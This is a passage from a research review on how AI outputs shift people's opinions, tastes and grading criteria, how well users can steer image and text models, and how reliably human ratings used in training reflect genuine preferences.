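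A new group of 50 people judged each set, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. They changed 32.72% of the answers on which the classifier differed from them. A comparison group that saw another person's answers changed 11.27%. Much of the gap was due to whether people believed the answers came from an AI or a person. Participants changed 16.84% of the disputed answers when the researchers presented the classifier's answers as a person's, and 31.84% when they presented a person's answers as an AI's.

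People who change an answer after seeing another one may simply be deferring to it. The more important result is that people's initial answers, given before they saw the classifier's response to that set, also became biased. These answers went from an unbiased 49.9% "more sad" at the start to 61.44% by the last of six blocks. People who saw human answers, and knew they were human, showed no such drift.

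In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots were travelling to the right. Those who worked with an algorithm that guessed about 25 percentage points too high began to overestimate too, by about two points more than before. In a follow-up where people worked only with that algorithm, they overestimated by five points on average. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

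People therefore underestimated a biased system's influence in these tasks, as they did in the writing experiments. But drifting towards an AI's judgements can be sensible. Someone who believes a classifier reads faces better than they do has good reason to learn from it, and in the dot task, learning from the accurate algorithm helped. Whether the drift does harm depends on the quality of the AI, which the person often can't check.

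### When an AI openly disagrees

In Glickman and Sharot's face task, people kept their answer about two-thirds of the time when the classifier disagreed, but their judgement still drifted. A University of Michigan finding reported in September 2026, that people often kept their view when an AI disagreed with them, therefore conflicts less than it seems to with evidence that AI can shift people's views.

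The results of these experiments depend on what counts as a change. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) separates a belief switch, in which someone abandons their initial stance, from a belief shift, in which they become more or less sure of it. Someone who goes from 5 to 4 on a five-point scale about standardised testing has shifted but not switched. Their change would affect a study's average rating but not its count of switches.

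An AI that disagrees also gives people something to argue with, unlike an autocomplete. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people talked with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Those who thought it was a person argued back more than those who knew it was an AI. Arguing makes people produce reasons for the view they already hold, which strengthens that view. The AI was more persuasive when people knew it was an AI, because they thought it could not be persuaded and saw less point in arguing. This advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and it disappeared when participants got a single message they couldn't reply to.

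Warnings about bias can make people harder to persuade when an assistant argues with them openly. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased towards the party they opposed, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. They also wrote more and argued more. A notice that mentioned bias without naming a side had less effect.

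This suggests two reasons why the autocomplete warnings failed. Science News compares them to the standard disclaimer that a chatbot can make mistakes, which gives people no reason to feel that the system is trying to persuade them. Autocomplete also makes its suggestions while people are in the middle of a sentence, so they have no turn in which to reply. No experiment has yet given the same warning to people using both kinds of system.

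### From opinions to tastes and creative goals

Of these experiments, the image experiment by Glickman and Sharot comes closest to designing a poster with AI. They asked the image model Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants looked at six faces of different races and genders and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing some of the generated images and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

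The participants had changed their beliefs about what a financial manager looks like, not their tastes. Such beliefs still guide creative work. If every poster the organiser sees is bright, she may conclude that jazz posters are supposed to be bright and revise her request, even though what she finds beautiful has not changed.

Seeing generated images can also change how good other images look. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), people evaluated job candidates whose profiles included photographs. Those who had first seen profiles with AI-generated faces rated the real candidates who followed lower than people who had seen only real faces did, although both groups rated the same later candidates. This suggests that the generated faces had become a standard of comparison. A plain photograph might also look worse after an hour of polished illustrations. But judging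 job candidates differs from choosing a style for oneself, and the experiment doesn't show that people come to want what they have seen.

Creative goals may be easier to change than political opinions because they are often vaguer. Jakesch and colleagues point out that people without firm attitudes may infer them from their own behaviour, and they chose social media as a topic partly because few people have entrenched views about it. The organiser's first idea for a poster is probably even less fixed than those views. The crowding-out account also seems to apply well to images, since a person reacting to four finished images has little time to imagine a fifth, just as a writer has little time to finish a thought before the grey text appears.

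Deference should carry over less well. An AI could know the answers in the face and dot tasks better than the participant did, but it can't know better than she does which poster she likes. She might still reasonably trust it on which one people can read from across the street. Arguments may matter less too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems changed people's minds about British policy more than elite debaters did. When they limited the AI to human message length and speed, it lost its advantage over coached debaters. They attribute the advantage to how much information an AI can supply, and facts are less useful for changing what someone finds attractive.

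A direct test would combine parts of these designs. Researchers could measure people's taste in posters weeks beforehand, then randomly assign them image models with a hidden bias towards muted or bright pictures. Another group would see the same generated images without requesting or choosing any. Afterwards, everyone would choose among posters that neither model had made. If the second group's taste shifted as much as the first's, exposure would be enough to explain the change. If it shifted less, requesting and choosing images would account for the rest.

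### How long the shifts last

The writing experiments measured opinions soon after the task. In the four-topic experiment, the gap of several weeks came before the writing, so it does not show how long the effect lasts. Glickman and Sharot also leave this question open.

Some effects of AI suggestions continue after the suggestions stop. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) describes an experiment by the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, who gave people a simulated medical diagnosis task and an AI that sometimes made mistakes. People followed the mistaken advice and kept making the same errors after the researchers took the AI away. However, they used the AI only once, and they were learning the skill from it, so they had no earlier habit to return to.

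Even a short-lived shift could matter to someone who writes or designs with the same assistant every day, because they may encounter its bias again before the last shift fades. In Glickman and Sharot's face task, people's own first answers barely leaned towards "more sad" in the first block with the classifier, but leaned further as the blocks went on. Studies that follow users over weeks could test whether small shifts in opinion or taste accumulate in the same way.

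## Tests of control with a fixed target, and users' own reports of control

Some researchers measure control by giving people a picture to reproduce with AI. Because the target is fixed, a poor match can't be explained by a change in preferences. Other researchers let people set their own goals and then ask how much control they felt. People do badly on the fixed-target tests, but they often report a lot of control when they choose the goal themselves.

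### What a model can produce and what a user can reach

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate two reasons why a result can disappoint. The model may be unable to make what the user wants, or it may be able to make it but the user can't get it to do so. They describe a user's goal with a reward function, r, which scores every possible output by how well it suits her purpose. If X is the set of all possible outputs, S is the set of outputs the model can produce and h is the output the user ends up with, then:

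r\*(X) − r(h) = [r\*(X) − r\*(S)] + [r\*(S) − r(h)]

Here r\*(X) is the score of the best output that could exist, and r\*(S) is the score of the best one the model can produce. The left-hand bracket is the producibility gap, and the right-hand one is the steerability gap. Suppose the jazz evening organiser would give her ideal poster 100 points, the best poster the model can make 90, and the one she ends up with 60. Of the 40-point shortfall, 10 points are due to the limits of the model and 30 to the difficulty of steering it.

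Looking at only one gap can be misleading. A model that always produced the same image would have no steerability gap, because every user would get the best image it can make, but it would be useless to nearly everyone. Vafa and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off. Image models start from a random number (the seed), so the same prompt can give different pictures. When they restricted a model to fewer seeds, users came closer to their targets, but the model could no longer match as wide a range of images.

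Measuring the organiser's steerability gap directly would require knowing her reward function and searching everything the model can produce for the poster she would like best. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by having a model generate an image and asking a user to reproduce it with the same model. Other people judge how far each attempt is from the goal image, and the attempt's score is minus that distance. The model has already produced the goal image, so the best achievable score is zero and there is no producibility gap. The steerability gap is then the distance between the goal image and the user's result.

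### How close people get to a target image

In the main experiment, 277 participants tried to reproduce 554 goal images, with five prompts for each. They used ten image models: DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, two versions of Flux, Ideogram v2 Turbo and Photon Flash. Other people rated how satisfied they would be with each result if they had been aiming for the goal image. They said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the results and very satisfied with 10%. Photon Flash gave the closest matches and DALL-E 2 the worst, but the models did not differ much.

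Practice within a session helped only a little. Judges found the fifth attempt closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74% for Photon Flash.

The model also often failed to follow prompts that described the target reasonably well. For 54% of first attempts, judges thought the user's prompt described the goal image better than it described the picture the model had made from it. The figure was 62% for fifth attempts, so revising the prompt didn't fix this.

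Real users can go back to an earlier image, so their best attempt may matter more than their last. On average, the best attempt scored 23% higher than the first on an automated measure of similarity to the goal image. To find out how much of this gain came from learning, Vafa and colleagues gave a language model each user's first prompt, without the goal image or any of the results, and asked it to write variations. With as many rewrites as the user had made, this procedure achieved 52% of the human improvement, and with 20 rewrites it achieved 87%. About half of the apparent progress in steering could therefore come from having more tries.

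Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sixty-two people tried to get a model to rewrite a news headline to match a given target, without using any of the target's new words in their prompts. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the final attempt was closer to the target than the first only about half the time.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. The blind-rewriting comparison will probably stay useful longer, because later tests can use it as a baseline for how much people would improve by luck.

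### Steering by picking images

Vafa and colleagues also tested a way of steering that needs only one prompt. After the first image, the model generates two variations of it, and the user either picks one or keeps the current image. The model then generates two variations of the chosen image. It makes each variation by adding a small random change to the numbers it generates the image from.

A large change of this kind helps early on, when the image is far from the target, but later it can undo what the user has achieved. The researchers therefore set the size for each round with a program trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error to earn a higher score. The program took into account the round number and whether the user had accepted a suggestion in the previous round. They trained it on a simulated user who always picked the image closest to the target.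 *The Steerability of Generative Models* (Bentley, 2025) calls the method Reinforcement Learning for Human Steering.

Five hundred people then tried to reproduce target images using Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and smaller model whose inner workings the researchers could alter. Some targets came from ordinary image captions, and others were abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words. The table shows how often the last image was closer to the target than the first was, and how much similarity to the target increased on average.

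| Steering method | Ordinary images: improved | Average gain | Tile patterns: improved | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 0.025 | 56.2% | 0.029 |
| Picking images, random changes | 62.0% | 0.040 | 66.8% | 0.053 |
| Picking images, learned changes | 74.2% | 0.053 | 70.7% | 0.072 |

The average gain from the learned method was more than twice the gain from rewriting. However, the researchers trained the method to raise the same automated similarity score they used to judge it, so human raters might see a smaller advantage.

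The method works well when the target can't change. If the organiser used it for a poster of her own, she would choose among the model's suggestions round after round, which would favour choice effects and system influence. She might end up closer to what she wanted at the start, or she might come to want what the model showed her. A fixed-target test can't show which would happen.

### How users adapt to a better model

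Users might do better simply because models improve. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, tested this in a preregistered experiment in December 2023. They recruited 2,059 people and analysed the results of 1,893. Each participant had up to 25 minutes and at least ten prompts to reproduce one of 15 target images, with a large bonus for those in the top fifth. The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3 without telling them which.

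The targets were existing pictures from image libraries, not images the model had generated. The results therefore mix the producibility gap with the steerability gap, but they show what users gain from an upgrade. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target by 0.0164 on a similarity scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and the extra words contained as large a share of nouns and adjectives as the rest, which suggests they added detail rather than padding.

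To separate the effect of the better model from that of better prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on both models. They generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores to reduce the influence of any one lucky image.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by DALL-E 2 users | Baseline | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (could be chance) | +0.0164 |

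Prompts written with DALL-E 2 achieved about half of the gain when run on DALL-E 3. The other half appeared only with prompts that people wrote while using DALL-E 3. Those prompts made no clear difference on DALL-E 2, so the users had adapted to what the new model could do with a description, rather than simply becoming better at describing pictures.

This is consistent with the weak learning that Vafa and colleagues found, since both effects are small. Adapting the prompts improved results by about a tenth of a standard deviation. People learn something about a model by using it, but not enough in a session of ten prompts to control it reliably.

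A third group used DALL-E 3 with its usual automatic rewriting of prompts by GPT-4, which participants did not know about. The rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, often because GPT-4 added unnecessary details or subtly changed what the user had asked for. The researchers could measure this loss only because they knew what the user was aiming for. If the organiser had found the same additions in her own poster, she might have liked them and never realised that she hadn't asked for them.

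### Reports from users who set their own goals

When people choose their own goals, researchers usually have to rely on users' own reports about the result. A newer steering method shows why these reports are hard to interpret. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks users questions with pictures before it generates an image. If someone asks for a hiking app icon, it might show a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail, and ask which should be the main element. The system then writes the prompt from the user's answers.

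The method did well in tests with simulated users who had fixed goals. Wen and colleagues then asked 128 people to design something of their own, such as a logo or a dream interior, within 15 minutes. Those who answered the system's questions rated the match between the image and their intention 19.8% higher than those who wrote and edited prompts.

Participants rated the match only after they had finished, so the 19.8% could be because the questions helped them get what they already wanted, changed what they wanted, or both. Wen and colleagues also say that the questions helped people form their intentions. Someone who chooses a mountain from four pictures may have had a mountain in mind all along, or may have started to want one on seeing it.

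Users do not always feel strongly in control. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2024) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. For the second story, the researchers randomly assigned the students to one of three ways of working. One group let the AI produce the idea, outline, draft and edits, and could only accept or reject them. Another group wrote the idea and outline themselves before the AI took over, and a third worked with the AI throughout.

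Afterwards, students rated from 1 to 7 how much the process had allowed "flexibility to achieve what you wanted". The average fell from 5.10 on the first day to 4.31 on the second among students who could only accept or reject the AI's text. The other groups showed no comparable fall. Students in the accept-or-reject group described feeling "super removed from the content of the story", and some said the AI's version had moved away from their vision.

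The way of working may not have caused this fall. Everyone wrote without AI first, so tiredness or the novelty of the second day could have affected the ratings. Hosanagar and Ahn compared the change in this group with the changes in the others, which would remove such effects, but the differences could have been due to chance. The arrangement was also unusually strict, as students were told not to offer any ideas of their own.

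People who can use an AI as they like tend to describe the experience differently, even when they take a lot of text from it. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, asked 200 people to write a short story and 400 to write a product pitch. Half of each group could use GPT-5 Mini. Some participants could earn a bonus for originality, and others for technical quality. Of those with the AI, 91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers asked it for at least one complete draft.

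Jo and Raghavan measured how much of each final text came from the AI by looking for sequences of words that had first appeared in its replies. In both tasks, most people used either a lot of the AI's text or very little. Even the heavy users wrote afterwards about keeping control and making the text sound like them, although many had made only small edits. These were free comments rather than ratings, so they don't show exactly how common or strong the feeling of control was.

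There is reason to doubt part of this account, because heavy users' stories were considerably more alike than stories people wrote alone, while light users' stories were generally as varied as unaided ones. A writer who thinks she has put a draft into her own voice may therefore have kept more of the AI's style than she realises. She may still have got what she wanted, if she wanted a conventional story. Participants were nearly always unhappy with the AI's first draft, and most asked for changes or edited it.

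People can also feel just as much in control of a system when they supervise it less well. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people wrote a cover letter with an assistant that offered five suggestions at a time, two of which contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake. Half the participants had watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half had watched a longer one that also explained how it worked.

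Relative to the length of their letters, the group with the longer explanation accepted more suggestions containing mistakes, and their finished letters had more errors. Yet both groups reported similarly high levels of control and ownership. In interviews, participants said they felt in control because they could decide when to ask for suggestions, turn them down and delete what they didn't like. Everyone had these options, however well they used them. With 48 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in felt control, but the interviews suggest that people judged their control by what the interface let them do.

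### Why felt control can be high when measured control is poor

Some of the contrast comes from comparing different tasks. Participants in the image tests could only send prompts or pick from suggestions, whereas most of those who reported high control were writing and could close the steerability gap themselves by replacing any words they disliked. Jo and Raghavan concluded that much of the variety in their participants' work came from such edits. The writers who reported high control may have been right that they had it. Participants in the headline test couldn't make such edits because they had to get the wording from the model.

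People might feel in control of an image model that they steer poorly, possibly because they change their goals to fit the output. The organiser who can't get a muted photograph may decide that an illustration is better, and then truthfully report that the system gave her what she wanted. Discovery, settling, a choice effect or system influence could each cause such a change. Tests with a fixed target can't explain this feeling of control, because the target image rules out any change of goal.

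There is some direct evidence that people lose track of their original goals. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, studied a system that asks questions and displays its assumptions about a request before it generates images, stories or video. One participant, after choosing among the system's options at each step, no longer knew whether the result was "what I wanted in the first place". But this person felt no ownership of the result, so a change of goal does not always leave people satisfied. The students who could only accept or reject ChatGPT's text could also have adopted its story as their goal, but many were unhappy with it. Goals may change more easily when people take part in making the changes.

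*Position* (2026) describes a 2023 collection of Midjourney prompts in which users' requests became more specific over repeated attempts. It explains this as users spelling out details they had expected the model to infer, which would mean they already wanted those details when they began. But prompts would also become more specific if users saw details they liked and began asking for them. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of what the users had in mind at the start, as well as their prompts.

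Another possibility is that people's own goals are easier to reach. The benchmark counts only images very close to the target as successes, while thousands of different posters might suit the organiser's event. In the formula, her reward function gives many outputs nearly the highest score, so even a clumsy user is likely to produce one of them. People can also choose goals they know how to describe, which they can't do when a researcher gives them a pattern of tiles.

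A user can reach a broad goal without steering the model. Suppose each new image has a 30% chance of satisfying the organiser, whatever she writes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five will satisfy her is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If her goal were narrower and each image had only a 5% chance, it would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. She would have the same influence over the model in both cases, but with the broad goal she would usually be satisfied and might well credit her own prompts. The success of blind rewriting shows that repeated tries raise the chance of success even with a narrow target.

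This explanation holds even if users' preferences don't change, and it almost certainly accounts for some of the contrast. It also suggests that poor benchmark scores make the problem look worse than it is for someone who only needs a pleasant picture. The scores are a better guide for a designer who has to match a client's brief or an illustrator who needs the same character on every page.

People who report control may also be describing ownership, the sense that a work is their own. Ownership usually rises with control, but it depends on other things too. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 writers for *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* and found that some based their sense of ownership on a text's style, others on its ideas and others on their own effort. The researchers gave them one of three writing systems that worked identically but presented the AI as a partner, a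 tool or a kind of magic. When the AI was presented as a partner, writers paid more attention to the ideas it had contributed. The presentation could therefore affect writers' sense of ownership without changing how well they could steer the system.

Putting effort into a prompt seems to increase people's sense of ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) summarises earlier work in which people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the stories an AI wrote for them. Longer prompts may also give people more real influence over the story, so this finding alone doesn't show whether effort or influence made the difference. The paper also describes a clearer difference between feeling ownership and crediting an author. When an AI wrote a whole postcard, people felt little ownership of it but still did not name the AI as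 its author.

Wang and Pushkarna asked separately about agency (the feeling of being in control of one's actions and their outcomes), control (being able to direct the creative process), ownership (the feeling that the work is one's own) and authorship (willingness to claim public credit). Eight people from the researchers' institution, most of them in technical jobs, used the system for half an hour and then rated each from 1 (diminished) to 5 (increased), with 3 meaning no change. The averages were 4.09 for agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship.

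Participants agreed fairly closely about control but differed widely about ownership. One said they might have felt more ownership if they had brought their own idea instead of exploring. The study was exploratory and had no comparison group, so it can't establish that the system increased anyone's sense of control. But it shows that a person can feel in charge of the process without feeling that the result is theirs.

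This pattern makes ownership a weak explanation for high reports of control. If people were confusing control with ownership, AI assistance should raise their sense of ownership or leave it intact, but it often lowers it. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people rated their ownership about one point lower when they wrote with generic AI suggestions than when they wrote unaided, and personalising the assistant recovered less than half of that loss. The idea that people feel in control because of the options they have while working fits the evidence better. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites research in which people felt more in control when they edited the AI's suggestions or chose which ones to use, much like the letter writers who valued being able to refuse.

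Refusing a model's output is a form of control, but it is narrower than steerability. The organiser can reject every poster a model generates and still have no way to get the one she wants. If researchers ask her only whether she felt in control, they can't tell from her answer whether she could steer the model or only refuse its posters.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these studies scored people's results against a record of what they had wanted beforehand. An experiment could do this without asking them to describe their wishes in words. Each participant would look through 60 varied posters for an event and mark every one they would be happy to use. The marks would record their original standard, and their number would show how broad it was.

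The researchers would then randomly assign participants to one of three tasks, all using the same image model and the same number of attempts. Some would make a poster for their own event. Others would make one for another participant, using the posters that person had marked as a guide. The rest would reproduce a single image. Afterwards, everyone would mark the 60 posters again according to their own taste, and rate their control and ownership separately. Independent judges would decide whether each result belonged with the posters marked at the start.

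| Explanation | Judged by the original standard | Second marking | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People move their goals to fit the output | Posters for people's own events often fail | Shifts towards the poster they made | People feel more control with their own goal than their results justify |
| Free goals are easier | People do about equally well with their own and borrowed goals, and worse with a single image | Changes little | Felt control rises and falls with success |
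| People report ownership as control | People do about equally well with their own and borrowed goals | Changes little | Both ratings are higher for people's own goals, despite equal success |

Borrowed goals are the important comparison because they are as broad as people's own goals, but participants can't change them to suit the result. If participants felt equally in control with both kinds of goal but felt more ownership of the posters made for their own goals, that would show that they can tell control from ownership.

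Chen and Risen's objection applies to the second marking, so some participants would need to mark the posters twice before using the model. Any shift between those two markings towards the poster they later made would show how much of the apparent change comes from imprecise marking.

One more group could test whether people feel in control even when their revisions have no effect. After the first prompt, the system would ignore these participants' revisions and show them images made by blind rewriting. If they reported as much control as people whose revisions took effect, high ratings of control in other studies would be weak evidence that users had influenced the result.

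## Studies of people grading AI output

In a fixed-target test, judges compare each result with an image that stays the same. People who use AI for their own projects judge the results by their own criteria, and grading can change those criteria. If their ratings rise, the output may have improved or their criteria may have changed.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem criteria drift. They had built EvalGen, a tool for software developers who need to check hundreds of outputs from a language model. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and generates several automatic checks for each one. A check is either a short program or instructions to another language model. Meanwhile, the developer marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

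Nine people who build products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. For their task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each entity. Its instructions were not to extract hashtags.

Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output. Participants also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns.

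Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and wasn't sure whether this broke the rule about hashtags. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Two others read the rule differently, one wanting "Nike" left out altogether and the other wanting it included without the hash sign.

These examples involve different kinds of change. The hashtag rule left out a case the participants hadn't considered, so they had to decide what they wanted. The proper-noun rule had no such omission, but the two participants relaxed it. They may have discovered that the strict version rejected useful answers, or settled for what the model could do.

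People's criteria can also change without their grades showing it. For example, one participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria ever settle completely, because the criteria depend on which outputs people happen to see. Teachers similarly revise their marking schemes as they read more students' work. But the study covered only nine people in one short session, so it can't show how common this drift is or whether it would stop. It also didn't measure how often people change a grade for no particular reason.

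*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool for people who use language models to score text. The paper accepts the earlier finding that people find their criteria by working through examples. It argues that people who score text also have to compare examples with different scores to learn which criteria separate them, and that they need rules that cover every case.

People's priorities may change less than their criteria. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers scored ideas on a fixed list of eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The weight of each quality in their overall scores did not change significantly. The participants in the EvalGen study had no fixed list, and much of their drift was in which criteria to use and what counted as meeting them.

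### DeepDrummer's blind comparison

The *DeepDrummer* experiment (Alain, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) allowed for changes in the user's taste. DeepDrummer generates two-second drum loops. It starts with a random pattern of four sounds, and a neural network called the critic predicts how likely the user is to like it. The system then makes small random changes to the pattern, favouring those that raise the prediction. The critic starts with no data on the user's taste and learns from each loop the user likes or dislikes.

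Alain and colleagues noted that comparing how many loops people like at the beginning and at the end is a flawed test of whether the critic learned. Even if the critic learned nothing, people might like 20% of the loops at first and 35% ten minutes later, simply because they had spent the time rating drum loops.

The experiment therefore had two phases. In the first, each of 25 people rated 80 loops while the critic learned. In the second, the critic stopped learning and the same people rated 60 new loops. Half of these loops came from the untrained critic and half from the trained one, in random order, and participants did not know which was which.

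In the second phase, participants liked 37% of the loops from the untrained critic and about 54% of those from the trained one. The trained critic did better for 18 of the 25 people, and for nine of them the difference was more than 20 percentage points. Growing leniency or boredom can't explain the gap, because either would have affected both sets of loops.

However, the second phase measured people's taste only after the training. If rating 80 loops had made them fonder of whatever the critic kept offering, that would also have raised the scores of the trained critic's loops. The result shows that DeepDrummer had learned to satisfy people's taste as it was by then, but not how much that taste had changed. Comparing the two phases wouldn't show this either, because the second phase included only loops that the critic in question gave at least a 95% chance of being liked.

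### Splitting a rise in satisfaction

To see why the choice of standard matters, suppose the jazz evening organiser could score her first and final posters from 0 to 10 by each of her standards.

| | First draft | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Original standard | 4 | 5 |
| Final standard | 6 | 8 |

If she rates each draft when she receives it, she gives the first one 4 and the final one 8. Her satisfaction has risen by 4 points, but these two ratings don't show why. Let O(d) be the score of a draft by her original standard and F(d) its score by her final standard, with d₁ as the first draft and d₂ as the final one. The rise can be split in two ways:

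F(d₂) − O(d₁) = [O(d₂) − O(d₁)] + [F(d₂) − O(d₂)] = 1 + 3

F(d₂) − O(d₁) = [F(d₂) − F(d₁)] + [F(d₁) − O(d₁)] = 2 + 2

In each line, the first bracket is the part due to better output and the second the part due to changed preferences. By the original standard, better output contributed 1 point and changed preferences contributed 3. By the final standard, each contributed 2 points.

The two answers differ because the organiser's new standard adds 2 points to the first draft's score but 3 to the final poster's. The extra point requires both the new standard and the final poster. Splitting it equally would attribute 1.5 points to better output and 2.5 to changed preferences, but no fact about the organiser makes an equal split correct.

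DeepDrummer's second phase corresponds to the bottom row of the table, and a fixed-target test to the top row. The bottom row is more useful if she changed because she discovered what she likes, since it better reflects what she was after. If she instead settled for what she could get, the top row is more useful because it shows how little progress she made towards her first aim.

The score of 5 is the hardest to obtain, because the organiser's standard may have changed by the time the final draft exists. Researchers can ask independent judges to score the final draft against a brief she wrote at the start, but the judges may misread the brief. They could also show the final draft to similar people who haven't worked on a poster, but this would estimate a group average rather than her own score.

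A person may also use the rating scale differently later. At the end, the organiser may give the first draft 6 because she likes it more, or because seeing bad posters for an hour has made her mark more generously. If she now adds 1 point to everything, her final ratings of 6 and 8 would be 5 and 7 on her old scale. The part due to changed preferences would then fall from 3 points to 2 by the original standard, and from 2 points to 1 by the final standard. The part due to better output would stay unchanged, because each estimate of it compares two scores from the same row.

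People who rated DeepDrummer's loops may have done something similar. Alain and colleagues noticed that new users tend to compare clips with one another, so a user may like a mediocre clip because it is better than the earlier ones.

Standards can also become stricter. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Among voters who picked a winner, the share who chose the stronger model showed no trend in 2024, when the site collected most of the votes. People's choices between two answers were therefore steadier than their judgements of whether either was good enough.

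### Whether ratings reflect preferences

Developers who train models on people's ratings assume that the ratings express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many may not. A rating may express a genuine preference, or one the person constructed on the spot. It may also be a non-attitude, meaning an answer from someone who has no view but has to give a rating. Or it may be an artefact of the task, for example because the person didn't read the response carefully.

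Ghafouri and colleagues drew part of their evidence from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone rated exactly the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person said "Hello", received a routine greeting and an offer of help, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

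They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting, which gives people nothing to have a preference about. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, including the answer about Kanye West, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. Four were artefacts, and one was a genuine but unsettled preference.

These proportions describe only ratings that were already inconsistent. Of all 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges rated by the same person, 19.9% had ratings that differed by 15 points or more. However, the median participant's rate was 56.4%, so inconsistency was not confined to a few careless people. The classification also depends on a judgment about what someone could reasonably have a view on. PRISM participants often saw up to four responses to the same prompt, so one person may have given a greeting different scores because the alternatives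 were better or worse.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful prompts are. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. For prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Consistent raters judged the prompts to be about 13 points more harmful on average than inconsistent raters did, so the errors from such inconsistency do not cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher harm ratings could be partly arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the least consistent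 raters would produce better models.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies, but reply that these persist among people who pass attention checks. Another objection is that developers could use statistical models that allow for more noise in some people's ratings. The researchers reply that a non-attitude and a constructed preference need different treatment, because only a constructed preference contains any information about what the person values.

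Another reply is that an unstable preference can still be real. Suppose someone chooses answer A over answer B in 75% of the situations where they compare the two. In the Boltzmann formula often used to train models on choices, this corresponds to β[U(A) − U(B)] = ln 3, or about 1.1. The person has a weak preference for A, and occasionally choosing B is consistent with the formula. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable, but they worry that the formula would treat someone with no preference, or someone reacting to irrelevant wording, in the same way.

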